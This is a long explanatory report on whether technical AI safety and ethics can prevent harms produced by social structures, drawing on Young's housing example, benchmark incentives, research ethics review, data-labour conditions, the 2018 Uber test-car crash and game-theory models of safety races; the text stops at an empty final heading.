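# Can technical safety and ethics alone prevent harms that come from social structures?

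## What is a structurally enabled harm?

A structurally enabled harm is one that a social structure makes likely, so changing one participant's behaviour would leave the risk much the same. Political philosophers developed the idea to think about housing, poverty and labour, and by 2019 writers on AI policy were applying it to artificial intelligence. The idea matters for AI because two common remedies for AI harms, building safer systems and working out how people ought to act, focus mostly on individual machines and people.

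### Sandy's case

The usual starting example is an invented case from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003). Sandy is a sales clerk and single mother of two. A developer has bought her building and plans to turn it into condominiums. She already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus to her job at a suburban mall, so she looks for a flat nearer work. The few near the mall cost too much. Most of the suburban flats she could afford are on the other side of the city, so she puts her savings into a down payment on a car. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from her job, but the landlord, like most, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She no longer has the money, and she and her children may end up homeless.

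The ordinary workings of planning, lending, construction and renting cause the shortage of decent cheap housing that Sandy faces. For instance, young professionals who want to live in the centre give investors a reason to pay for conversions like the one that forced Sandy out, but no one can trace her eviction to any one of those buyers. Nobody's bad behaviour explains her situation, since the letting agent goes out of his way to help, the landlord who sold did what law and custom allow, and Sandy herself holds down a steady job and looks after her children. Young also rules out plain bad luck, such as being struck by lightning, because the shortage is predictable in a city with a healthy market economy and little large-scale non-profit building.

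A *social structure* limits Sandy's choices. It consists of the rules, incentives, resources and positions that shape which options people have and what they must give up to take each one. Young's account also includes everyday routines and physical things, such as the highways and rail lines that past planners left behind. She argues that a structure exists only in what people do, not as an object apart from them, and that they keep it going by acting sensibly within it. For example, families who move to the suburbs because they expect more comfort help to bring better schools and shops there, and they drain resources from the neighbourhoods they leave.

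Young calls Sandy's predicament a *structural injustice*, her term for social processes that put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation while benefiting others, often without individual wrongdoing. But a structure can also cause harm without injustice. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), imagines households that all burn fallen wood from the forest and so pollute the air they share. This harm is structural, but calling it an injustice would be a stretch. Wolff thinks society still has strong reason to act. The wider notion of harm is enough for questions about prevention, since one can ask what would clear the smoke without deciding whether it wrongs anyone.

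### Changing one agent

A harm is structurally enabled if a change in one agent's behavior would not have made it much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) propose this test in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. If the change would have greatly reduced the risk, policy can target that agent. If the risk would have stayed about the same, the problem lies in the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

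An *individually caused harm* is one that would not have happened if one identifiable person, organisation or machine had behaved differently. A harm can be both individually caused and structurally enabled, as Sandy's homelessness is. It was individually caused because she would have a home this month if the last landlord had waived the deposit. It was also structurally enabled because the next tenant with her wages and commute would face the same rents, the same two-year queue and the same demand for a deposit. "Individually caused" describes a particular event, while "structurally enabled" describes how likely such events are for anyone in that position.

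One weakness of the test is that "one agent" could mean a tenant or a legislature, and some agents can change a structure by themselves. Wolff reports that several critics think Young separates structure from blameworthy conduct too sharply, because powerful people and companies can create harmful structures on purpose. The political theorist Maeve McKeown, whose typology Browne and McKeown summarise in their introduction, calls a structural injustice "pure" only if nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it. She calls an injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could remedy a foreseeable outcome but fail to, and "deliberate" when they keep it going because they benefit. In avoidable and deliberate cases, the risk might fall a great deal if a single agent acted differently. The test therefore works best on agents who act within the rules. When those who control the rules change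 them, they make a *structural intervention*, which is a change to rules, incentives or institutions rather than to one system or one person.

### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe devised their test because they thought the usual way of sorting AI risks left something out. Analysts distinguished *accidents*, in which a system behaves in a way nobody intended (a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone), from *misuse*, in which a person uses a system unethically (someone fakes a video to disrupt an election). Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. The matching remedies are more careful engineering, ethical guidelines for users and engineers, limits on plainly dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits.

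A technology can also do damage when it works as designed and nobody abuses it. The essay's historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. In one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war that few had sought. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, so the example is more an illustration of a structural cause than proof of one.

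To accidents and misuse, then, Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective, and it runs in two directions.

AI can change structures. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state keeping weapons that would survive a first strike. If AI helped states track submarines and mobile missiles, even a government with purely defensive aims would feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. Any resulting war need not involve an AI system. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. They place some economic worries in the same category, such as markets that move towards monopoly because AI favours large firms.

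Structures also change how people build and deploy AI. Career and market pressure can make a risky shortcut look reasonable to competent engineers, as it did at Uber before a test car killed someone in 2018. Such a harm may look like a plain accident until someone asks why the people involved made the choices they did.

The idea has since entered technical work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research agenda on severe harms from advanced AI, sorts risks into misuse, misalignment (the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent), mistakes and structural risks. It defines structural risks as harms that arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls. This is close to Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 test but a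 little stricter, because it requires that the harm would still have happened, not just that the level of risk would have stayed the same. Waiving the deposit would have prevented Sandy's homelessness but left the risk to tenants like her unchanged, so her case could count as structural under the 2019 test but not under the agenda's definition.

### Blame and structure together

A person can be to blame for a harm that social structures also helped cause. The clearest examples come from outside AI. Browne and McKeown describe the political scientist Catherine Lu's discussion of Mary Johns, an Indigenous woman whose murder in 1982 later became a focal point of Canada's national inquiry into missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. Lu holds that punishing a killer is important but never enough, because the conditions that expose Indigenous women to violence remain after the trial. Wolff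 makes the same point about police forces. Dismissing a couple of racist officers may make the news, but the problem will return if the organisation rewards racism.

Even in Sandy's story, the landlord may well have been at fault by Young's own standard. Young mentions in passing that the old building was falling apart, and she says later in the lecture that landlords who fail to maintain their buildings deserve blame and some punishment. But repairing the building would not have lowered rents near the mall. Young keeps ordinary blame for wrongs like neglecting a building and adds a separate theory of shared responsibility for the structure.

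People who work on AI risk have found this point harder to settle, partly because the words carry moral overtones. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that most of the risk of human extinction from AI is structural, "like climate change". (The "x" stands for "existential".) He also insists that developers would be culpable. In his view, "accident" wrongly excuses them, since they should have known better, and "misuse" wrongly suggests that they wanted the disaster. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post, saying that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" sounds as if no person or company did wrong. Krueger granted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but he worried that without the structural description people would simply tell developers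 to be more careful and overlook the incentives that push them towards less caution. Since readers may take the words either way, there is good reason to ask about fault and structure separately.

### Is structural risk a class of its own?

Almost any risk has structural causes somewhere in its history. Nearly everyone who causes an accident acts under pressure, as Uber's engineers may have, and even a fraudster responds to how much fraud pays. A category that included every risk with structural causes would be useless for deciding what to work on.

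*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a perspective one can take on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category of risk. On this view, it no longer makes sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, or how much effort "structural risk" deserves compared with the rest. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given risk, and whether changing them would reduce it more than some other measure would. The post allows that people may still reserve the label for risks in which structural causes are especially important, provided they say so and accept a vague boundary. In the discussion below the post, its author went further and called the division into accident, misuse and structural risks mostly an unnecessary abstraction, because failures usually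 mix bad intent, incompetence and incentives, and no one can say what "mostly incentives" means.

This reply seems right, and it matters in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* treats structural risks as a class, notes that each one often needs its own approach, and leaves the whole class out of its scope. That is a reasonable way to limit a technical paper, but readers may assume that the remaining classes have no structural causes, even though a laboratory's incentives may also affect how well it prevents misuse and misalignment. "Structurally enabled harm" is therefore best read as a matter of degree. The term fits better when a change in any one participant's conduct would have less effect on the risk.

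### The two remedies, and three claims about them

*Technical safety* is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and avoid causing harm. *Alignment* is the part that tries to make a system act on the intended goals or values. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field's agenda to five engineering problems: avoiding unwanted side effects, preventing systems from exploiting flaws in their reward signal, overseeing work that people cannot easily check, exploring safely, and staying reliable when conditions change.

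Some writers use "AI safety" far more widely. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and concentrated economic power. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats safety as a property of a whole arrangement of machines, people, organisations and their economic setting, so that no component is safe or unsafe alone. Leading developers use the term more narrowly. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the dominant definition in their safety frameworks covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, to which the *International AI Safety Report* adds systemic risks. Both wide readings have merit, but whether safety would be enough is a real question only in the engineering sense. On the wide readings, any institutional reform that reduced harm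 from AI would count as safety work, so the answer would be yes almost by definition.

*Normative ethics* is the study of what people ought to do and why. In the narrow sense, it covers individual conduct, such as whether an engineer should refuse to ship a product. In the broad sense, it also covers what makes institutions just, the primary subject of John Rawls's theory of justice. "AI ethics" usually refers to a different field, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, often empirically.

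With the terms fixed, three claims need separating:

1. Technical safety and normative ethics contribute nothing against structurally enabled harm.
2. They help, but they do not suffice.
3. They suffice only if "ethics" includes political philosophy and social science.

Technical safety and ethics can help prevent some structurally enabled harms. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that much of its technical work is likely to be relevant to structural risks as well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accept that more and better engineers might have helped at Uber. A working brake, or a person who refuses to cut a corner, prevents some harm even when social structures make harm more likely.

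The second and third claims are the serious ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe hold the second for engineering: technical investment is "not sufficient", and reducing risk also means changing the pressures on the people involved. Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, extend it to accountability. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited personal data, the public and regulators focused on the illegal sharing of the data. A regulator could punish that offence and leave lawful political targeting by AI as widespread as before. The example is persuasive about one law aimed at one kind of offence, but it doesn't show that a better-designed law would fail, and such a law would itself be a structural intervention.

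Defenders of the third claim can reply that ethics has never been limited to personal conduct. In a review of Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, Risse (2011) says he cannot see which of her concerns, including housing, Rawls's theory could not cover. But he also says that why people stay poor, and which welfare programmes get them out of poverty, "are not philosophical questions". His review supports including political philosophy and shows why the claim must also mention social science. The remaining disagreement is partly about words, since both camps want someone to study institutions and find out what changes them. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that where the boundary of AI safety is drawn affects what people in the field read, whom they work with, and whom the public treats as an expert, and the same is true of ethics.

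## How can ordinary research practice produce harm without a wrongdoer?

Sandy's predicament came from people doing ordinary things, and AI research can cause harm in much the same way. Researchers compete for the best score on a shared test, review boards approve studies that treat their participants well, and companies pay contractors to label data. Each practice has a sensible purpose, and most people involved mean no harm, but each also steers effort or attention in ways that leave somebody worse off.

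### From a shared test to a narrower field

A *benchmark* is a set of test items with agreed answers and a rule for scoring responses. A leaderboard ranks systems by their scores. The practice took hold in the 1980s, after a prominent critic complained that the glamour of theory was distracting researchers from performance. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the remedy to the speech-recognition researcher Frederick Jelinek, who promoted a "Common Task Framework" in which every team worked on the same problem with the same data. DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s, and according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency had the authority and money to make it the norm. This was a structural intervention, in which one funder changed how a whole field worked by changing the rules.

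In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) describe how, under the current rules, a lab that beats the previous best result gains praise, citations, downloads, investment and the trust of institutions, which give it more influence over what the field does next. Competing takes computing power, private data and many engineers, so the rewards go increasingly to well-funded industry labs. A researcher elsewhere can chase the same scores with less money, or work on something the popular tests don't measure and risk going unnoticed.

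A lab might have to decide whether to collect training data in a less-used language. Good data cost money to find, label and filter. Most popular language-model benchmarks test only English, so the new data would do little for the lab's scores, and the lab buys more English data instead. Speakers of the other language get a worse system, and researchers who specialise in it get less attention. This can happen even if nobody involved has anything against the language. If one lab did buy the data, its rivals would still face the same choice.

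Others have noticed the same narrowing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that when only a record score earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". They partly blame benchmarks for the rapid decline of several older approaches, such as support vector machines, after deep learning took off around 2014. This is hard to establish, since those approaches may have declined only because deep learning worked better. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) makes the more modest claim that a method must suit the tests the community happens to accept before anyone will regard it as a success.

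Some benchmark scandals have a plausible wrongdoer. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the company's results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI for funding FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and keeping the partnership secret until it released a model that it promoted with its FrontierMath results. Disclosure rules and penalties could deal with such cases, but they would not help the less-used language.

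### How good are the tests?

Narrower research would matter less if the tests measured something worthwhile. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked this for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and cut these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with an automated screen. From these, 29 experts selected and coded the final 445 benchmarks. The experts looked for *construct validity*, the degree to which a score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or harmlessness.

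Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment often had this problem, since people disagree about what counts as "harmless". Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the test measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks.

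The review by Bean and colleagues can't support a conclusion as strong as Branford and Kraft's, that many benchmarks are "largely useless, misleading". Bean and colleagues counted what articles reported, and a test can be sound even if its makers never defended it. They judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school maths problems, to be generally valid for school maths. They add that it is less clear what the scores mean when people use them as evidence of logical reasoning, and that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals were in their training data. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, and when two people coded the same 46 articles, they agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

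### Is it oppression?

Branford and Kraft also make the stronger moral claim that benchmarking involves four of the five "faces" of oppression Young listed in 1990. The four are exploitation (some people's work enriches others), marginalisation (exclusion from taking part), powerlessness (taking part with no say over the terms) and cultural imperialism (one group's outlook treated as the neutral standard).

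The argument for this is conceptual. Branford and Kraft do not measure how many researchers changed topic because of a leaderboard, or how much large labs gained from other people's work. Their best evidence of cultural imperialism is earlier research, co-written by Kraft, on 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Powerlessness is the weakest fit. They acknowledge that Young had in mind people outside the professions, who take orders and get little respect, whereas AI researchers are skilled and credentialed. They reply that researchers, rather like athletes, still compete under rules they did not write. But that is true of most professions with shared standards, and "oppression" seems too strong a word for it.

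They are more convincing when they answer the objection that some research is just expensive. They argue that the field chose which achievements to count, and that a different choice would have made other work, some of it cheaper, count as progress. They also call the injustice "avoidable" in McKeown's sense, because influential labs could change the practice. One can accept that benchmarks narrow research and that powerful labs should address this without accepting that well-paid researchers are oppressed.

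### The case for benchmarks

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts nearly every complaint about benchmarks, including that they invite gaming, favour large companies and depend on badly treated workers. He defends them because they have been good at ranking models. A model's accuracy on one set of images is a poor guide to its accuracy on another, but the order of models tends to stay the same. Researchers tested this with ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images built to be as large as ImageNet but otherwise unlike it. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

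Shared tests can also help outsiders. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood began to change minds. His account complicates the claim that benchmarks protect established methods. Working without shared tests may also be worse. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) warns that truly objective comparison is difficult or impossible in science and engineering, where researchers often test their own algorithms on data they already know.

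The defence is weaker for today's language models. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) points out that rankings are stable only when all the models have trained on the same data, and language models train on different and largely unknown parts of the internet. A model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test. Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test. He also notes that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding weak models can change the order of the top ones.

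Even a perfect ranking would not solve the structural problem, because an accurate test of English still draws effort away from other languages. A lone researcher who ignores the leaderboard suffers for it and changes little. Conference organisers, funders, regulators and the labs whose announcements make a benchmark famous could change the practice, because they set its terms. Some reformers want conferences to change what they publish, and *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) argues that the field should value ideas, with experiments tailored to them, above small gains on a leaderboard. Branford and Kraft want regulators to provide places where affected people can help decide what to test. DARPA's success in the 1980s suggests that a determined funder could change the field again.

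### What ethics review leaves out

Universities in the United States have institutional review boards to keep research from hurting people. Under federal regulations called the Common Rule, a board must check that the risks to participants are reasonable given any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same clause, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), boards should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, among the risks they are responsible for. Universities such as The Chicago School pass this instruction on to their researchers.

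There are good reasons for this limit. The system grew out of scandals in which investigators abused the people they studied, and a board can help prevent such abuse by checking a consent form or a drug dose. It is much less able to predict how strangers will use a finding in ten years. A board that could reject studies because of the policies they might support could also become a censor. Still, the clause is lopsided, because boards weigh the value of new knowledge in a study's favour but disregard the harm that people may later do with it.

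Suppose a team builds software that predicts where crimes will happen, and tests it with police officers who have agreed to take part. The board can protect the officers, but the people most at risk live in the neighbourhoods where police forces may use the software years later. An advisory committee to the US health department says in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards commonly consider risks to people other than participants, and to their communities, although the regulations barely address them. That may help people put at risk by the trial itself. Once the team publishes its method and a police force adopts it, the harm looks much more like the long-range effects that the clause excludes.

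No one has to behave badly for the neighbourhood to be harmed. The researchers need approval to begin, and they gain nothing by raising harms that the board will not consider. The board has done its duty once the participants are safe. Much AI research never reaches a board, because training a model on public text may not legally count as research on human subjects.

The philosopher Alex John London thinks a longer list of risks would not solve the problem. In *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (2024), he considers the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind the US rules. He credits it with giving believable assurance that studies will respect their participants, but says that it deals only with direct interactions between investigators and participants. Many AI-ethics frameworks now copy it. London identifies several things that such frameworks miss:

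- **Institutions.** A health system may serve some groups badly because of decades of exclusion, and no single researcher can put that right.
- **People with power over research.** Politicians, company executives, philanthropic officers and the heads of funding agencies decide much of what gets studied, and ethics oversight seldom reaches them.
- **Whole portfolios of studies.** Every trial in a set of cancer trials might be worthwhile, yet the set as a whole might favour the health needs of well-off patients.
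- **Shared responsibility.** When a new technology puts people out of work, society owes them help, but the inventor is not the only one who should provide it.

The cancer example is the most telling, because a board could review every trial perfectly and still miss the problem. Asking researchers to be more conscientious also has limits, since each can justify her own trial and none controls the mix of trials.

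Stanford University has tried to fill part of the gap with its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to participating grant programmes must describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A multidisciplinary panel then discusses the statement with them, and they can receive the money only after completing the process. This gives researchers a reason to think about the harms that the Common Rule sets aside, at a stage when they can still change the design. Funders can adopt this kind of review without waiting for the government to amend the regulation. But the panel reviews projects one at a time, so it would not by itself correct a lopsided portfolio. Funders could do that by reviewing all their projects together.

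### The people who label the data

Making AI systems safer for users can harm the people who must look at disturbing material as part of the work. A developer who wants a chatbot to refuse to produce abuse, or a filter to detect it, needs examples of abuse and people to label them. Workers read or view violent, sexual and hateful content and mark what is wrong with it. Others compare a model's answers and pick the less harmful one, and the developer trains the model to give answers like those.

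Branford and Kraft, drawing on Gebrekidan (2024) and Kapania and colleagues (2026), report that data workers often face low and unstable pay, gig contracts, isolation, and physical and psychological distress. According to the title of Gebrekidan's account, content moderation left many African data workers with mental health issues and drug dependency. Moderators remove posts and annotators label training data, but both jobs can involve hours of exposure to the same kind of material. This evidence does not establish how common such injuries are among people who do safety labelling.

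Branford and Kraft cite research by Miceli and Posada (2022) suggesting that annotators have little power, even though they decide which answers count as right. Annotators depend on the income and work under strict instructions and close supervision, so their labels are likely to reflect the client's judgement more than their own.

Subcontracting makes it harder to say who should fix this, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands. A developer may buy labelling from a contractor, which may recruit through another firm or an online platform. The developer sets the task and the budget but does not employ the workers. The contractor employs them but did not choose the material, and if it pays for higher wages or counselling, it may lose the next contract to a cheaper rival. Each firm can truthfully say it controls only part of the arrangement.

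Sharma (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, a thesis on AI supply chains, argues that power is concentrated among the multinational companies at the end of the chain, which can influence and disrupt the arrangements that supply them. Sharma therefore holds these companies morally responsible, and puts labour exploitation in McKeown's "deliberate" category because, in Sharma's view, they maintain the arrangements on purpose. The thesis is applied philosophy, so it better supports a claim about who should answer for bad conditions than a claim about how bad they are. Still, the practical argument that large buyers can improve conditions is convincing. One contractor that raises its prices may lose business, whereas a large buyer that wrote minimum pay, exposure limits and health care into every contract would change the terms for all its suppliers. Governments could go further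 and make such terms compulsory for every buyer.

### Which harms safety research examines

Researchers have paid little attention to labour and data work. In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro found that these were the main subject of only 58 of 4,226 AI-ethics papers. Their broader aim was to learn which harms safety research examines, with a focus on racial harm.

They gathered the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten major conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model first sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning. Another model then checked the safety and ethics classifications and recorded each paper's methods, any harm to people that the paper mentioned, and how it treated race. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

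Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the papers accepted at these conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, slightly more than the share of ethics papers. Only 8 of the safety papers mention race in their titles or abstracts, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. About 11% of safety papers mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of the 254 papers in either field that focus on race, only 3 describe the racial harm in the language of safety. Several papers found that safety measures, including hate-speech filters, methods for making models less toxic, and alignment training, harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English, but these papers presented the harm as an ethics problem.

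Silva and Oduro told the model to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so the near-absence of race from safety papers is partly a product of their definitions. They acknowledge this and offer three checks that they regard as independent of the labels. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on which papers count as safety. The other two, the words that abstracts use for racial harm and the conferences where the papers appear, are better evidence. Three ethics conferences published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all the papers.

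The definition of safety was also narrow. *Mind the Gap!* used a broader definition and labelled 1,882 of the same papers as safety, but Silva and Oduro classified only 27.3% of those as safety in their first pass. They read no full texts and left out workshops, journals and company reports. To check the labels, they ran a second model on samples of the papers. One of the two researchers then reviewed the 131 disagreements by hand and sided with the original label in 73% of them. They also found papers naming Black communities that the original model had missed, so the count of 77 such papers, all in ethics, is a minimum.

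Silva and Oduro explain the pattern using the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, as representing all humanity. On their reading, AI safety has inherited that idea of whom to protect. The counts are consistent with this, but they cannot show why researchers chose their topics. Ease of measurement may also play a part, since nearly 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics and only about 1% study people. Just 28 papers deal mainly with controlling untrusted systems, deceptive scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are among the catastrophic dangers that researchers cite to justify the field. If conferences favour work that researchers can score automatically, both racial harm in deployed systems and catastrophic risk will tend to be neglected, whatever individual researchers care about.

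Developers could widen the scope of safety without waiting for the conferences. Most safety frameworks that developers have published set no threshold for discriminatory harm, but Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use, and NVIDIA's requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

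## How does competition shape what gets deployed?

A company that spends longer on safety testing may lose customers, investors or prestige to a rival that tests less. Writers on AI risk often illustrate this with a 2018 crash in which a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators' findings support only part of the usual account.

### Two accounts of the Uber crash

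On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. In the driver's seat was an employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

Eleven months later, Zwetsloot and Dafoe put much of the blame on incentives. They write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

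*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, describes two systems that could have braked and gives technical reasons for the limits on each. Volvo's factory-fitted system switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and that the car's brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

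Uber's own system could brake, but its engineers had made it wait for one second after detecting an emergency because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If a collision was unavoidable by the end of that second, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

These reasons are compatible with the ones Zwetsloot and Dafoe give, since a car that brakes for obstacles that aren't there is both dangerous and embarrassing. Other vehicles had already rear-ended Uber's self-driving test cars 25 times in about eighteen months. But none of the NTSB's nineteen findings mentions competitors.

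### Technical, individual and organisational causes

The technical failure was worse than Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account suggests. Uber's system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. By the time it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, preventing the crash would have required harder braking than Uber allowed.

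Better engineering would probably have saved Herzberg. Volvo simulated twenty versions of her movements with its factory system switched on. The car missed her in seventeen and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software and found that the car would have braked in time. Both companies had an interest in these results, but independent track tests also showed that the Volvo system could avoid the collision or greatly reduce the car's speed.

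The operator in the driver's seat could also have saved her. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

The NTSB found that an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber lay behind both failures. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division or safety plan, and its head of operations, who also served as safety manager, had no experience in safety management. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. People are very bad at monitoring a machine that seldom fails, and the NTSB concluded that Uber had not done enough to address this risk.

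Uber had made the problem worse in the autumn of 2017 by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. A new tablet had made record-keeping easier, and Uber told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. This is the NTSB's best evidence that Uber put speed ahead of care, but it doesn't show that competition was the reason.

Herzberg's death counts as individually caused under the test at the start of this report, because she would probably have lived if the operator had been watching. It also counts as structurally enabled, because a different operator, alone at night in a car that almost always drove itself, might well have looked away too. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019)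 reports that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, set up a separate safety department and changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking system could stay on. The radar change suggests that Uber could have removed that technical obstacle before the crash if it had taken the time. Arizona did not change its rules, so when the NTSB published its report, any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

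The crash is therefore strong evidence that an organisation can make a fatal mistake likely, but weaker evidence that competition can. A simple game theory model shows more clearly how competition alone could do so.

### A race that both developers would rather avoid

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to finish their safety tests before release (careful) or skip some of them (fast). The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. Each payoff covers everything the developer cares about, including profit, reputation and its own share of any damage.

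| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. So A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

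Trust does not help here, because A would go fast even if it were certain that B would keep a promise to be careful. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability p, A expects 3p from being careful and 4p + (1 − p) = 3p + 1 from going fast. Going fast is therefore better by 1 for every value of p.

A developer with stricter principles might be careful anyway. It would then get 0 while its rival got 4. The public would face one hastily tested system instead of two, which could be a real gain, but the careful company might not last long enough to keep providing it. (What would happen if everyone acted rightly is a separate question.)

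Now suppose that a regulator imposes a penalty worth 2 on any developer that goes fast:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A is fast** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Being careful is now better for A whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 2 if B is careful, and 0 instead of −1 if B is not. The same is true for B, so both are careful, both get 3, and neither incurs the penalty. Neither developer has become more ethical or learned anything new about safety.

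Any penalty above 1 would work, because a developer gains only 1 by going fast. But if the regulator misses some offenders, a penalty of 2 deters only when the chance of getting caught is more than half. The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, A will be careful, B will go fast, and A will get 0. A got 1 with no regulation, so it would have good reason to lobby against the rule. The need to bind everyone is one reason races between countries are harder to stop than races between companies. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out, a country's legislature and courts can bind all its companies, but no comparable authority can bind all countries.

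There are at least two other ways out. One is to reduce the competitive disadvantage of being careful, which is where technical safety can help most. If a new testing method raised the payoff for being careful by 2, a careful developer would get 5 against a careful rival and 2 against a fast one. In each case it would do better than by going fast, so the dilemma would disappear without a regulator. Some safety research may work like this, but a method that makes systems safer while delaying their release by months would not.

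The other way out is repetition. Suppose the developers face the same choice again and again, and each will go fast forever once the other has done so. A developer that goes fast first gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so it will stay careful if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This fails if the developers can't see what the other is doing, or if they believe that whoever wins the current round will win for good, as some people in AI believe about the most advanced systems.

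### When assurance is enough

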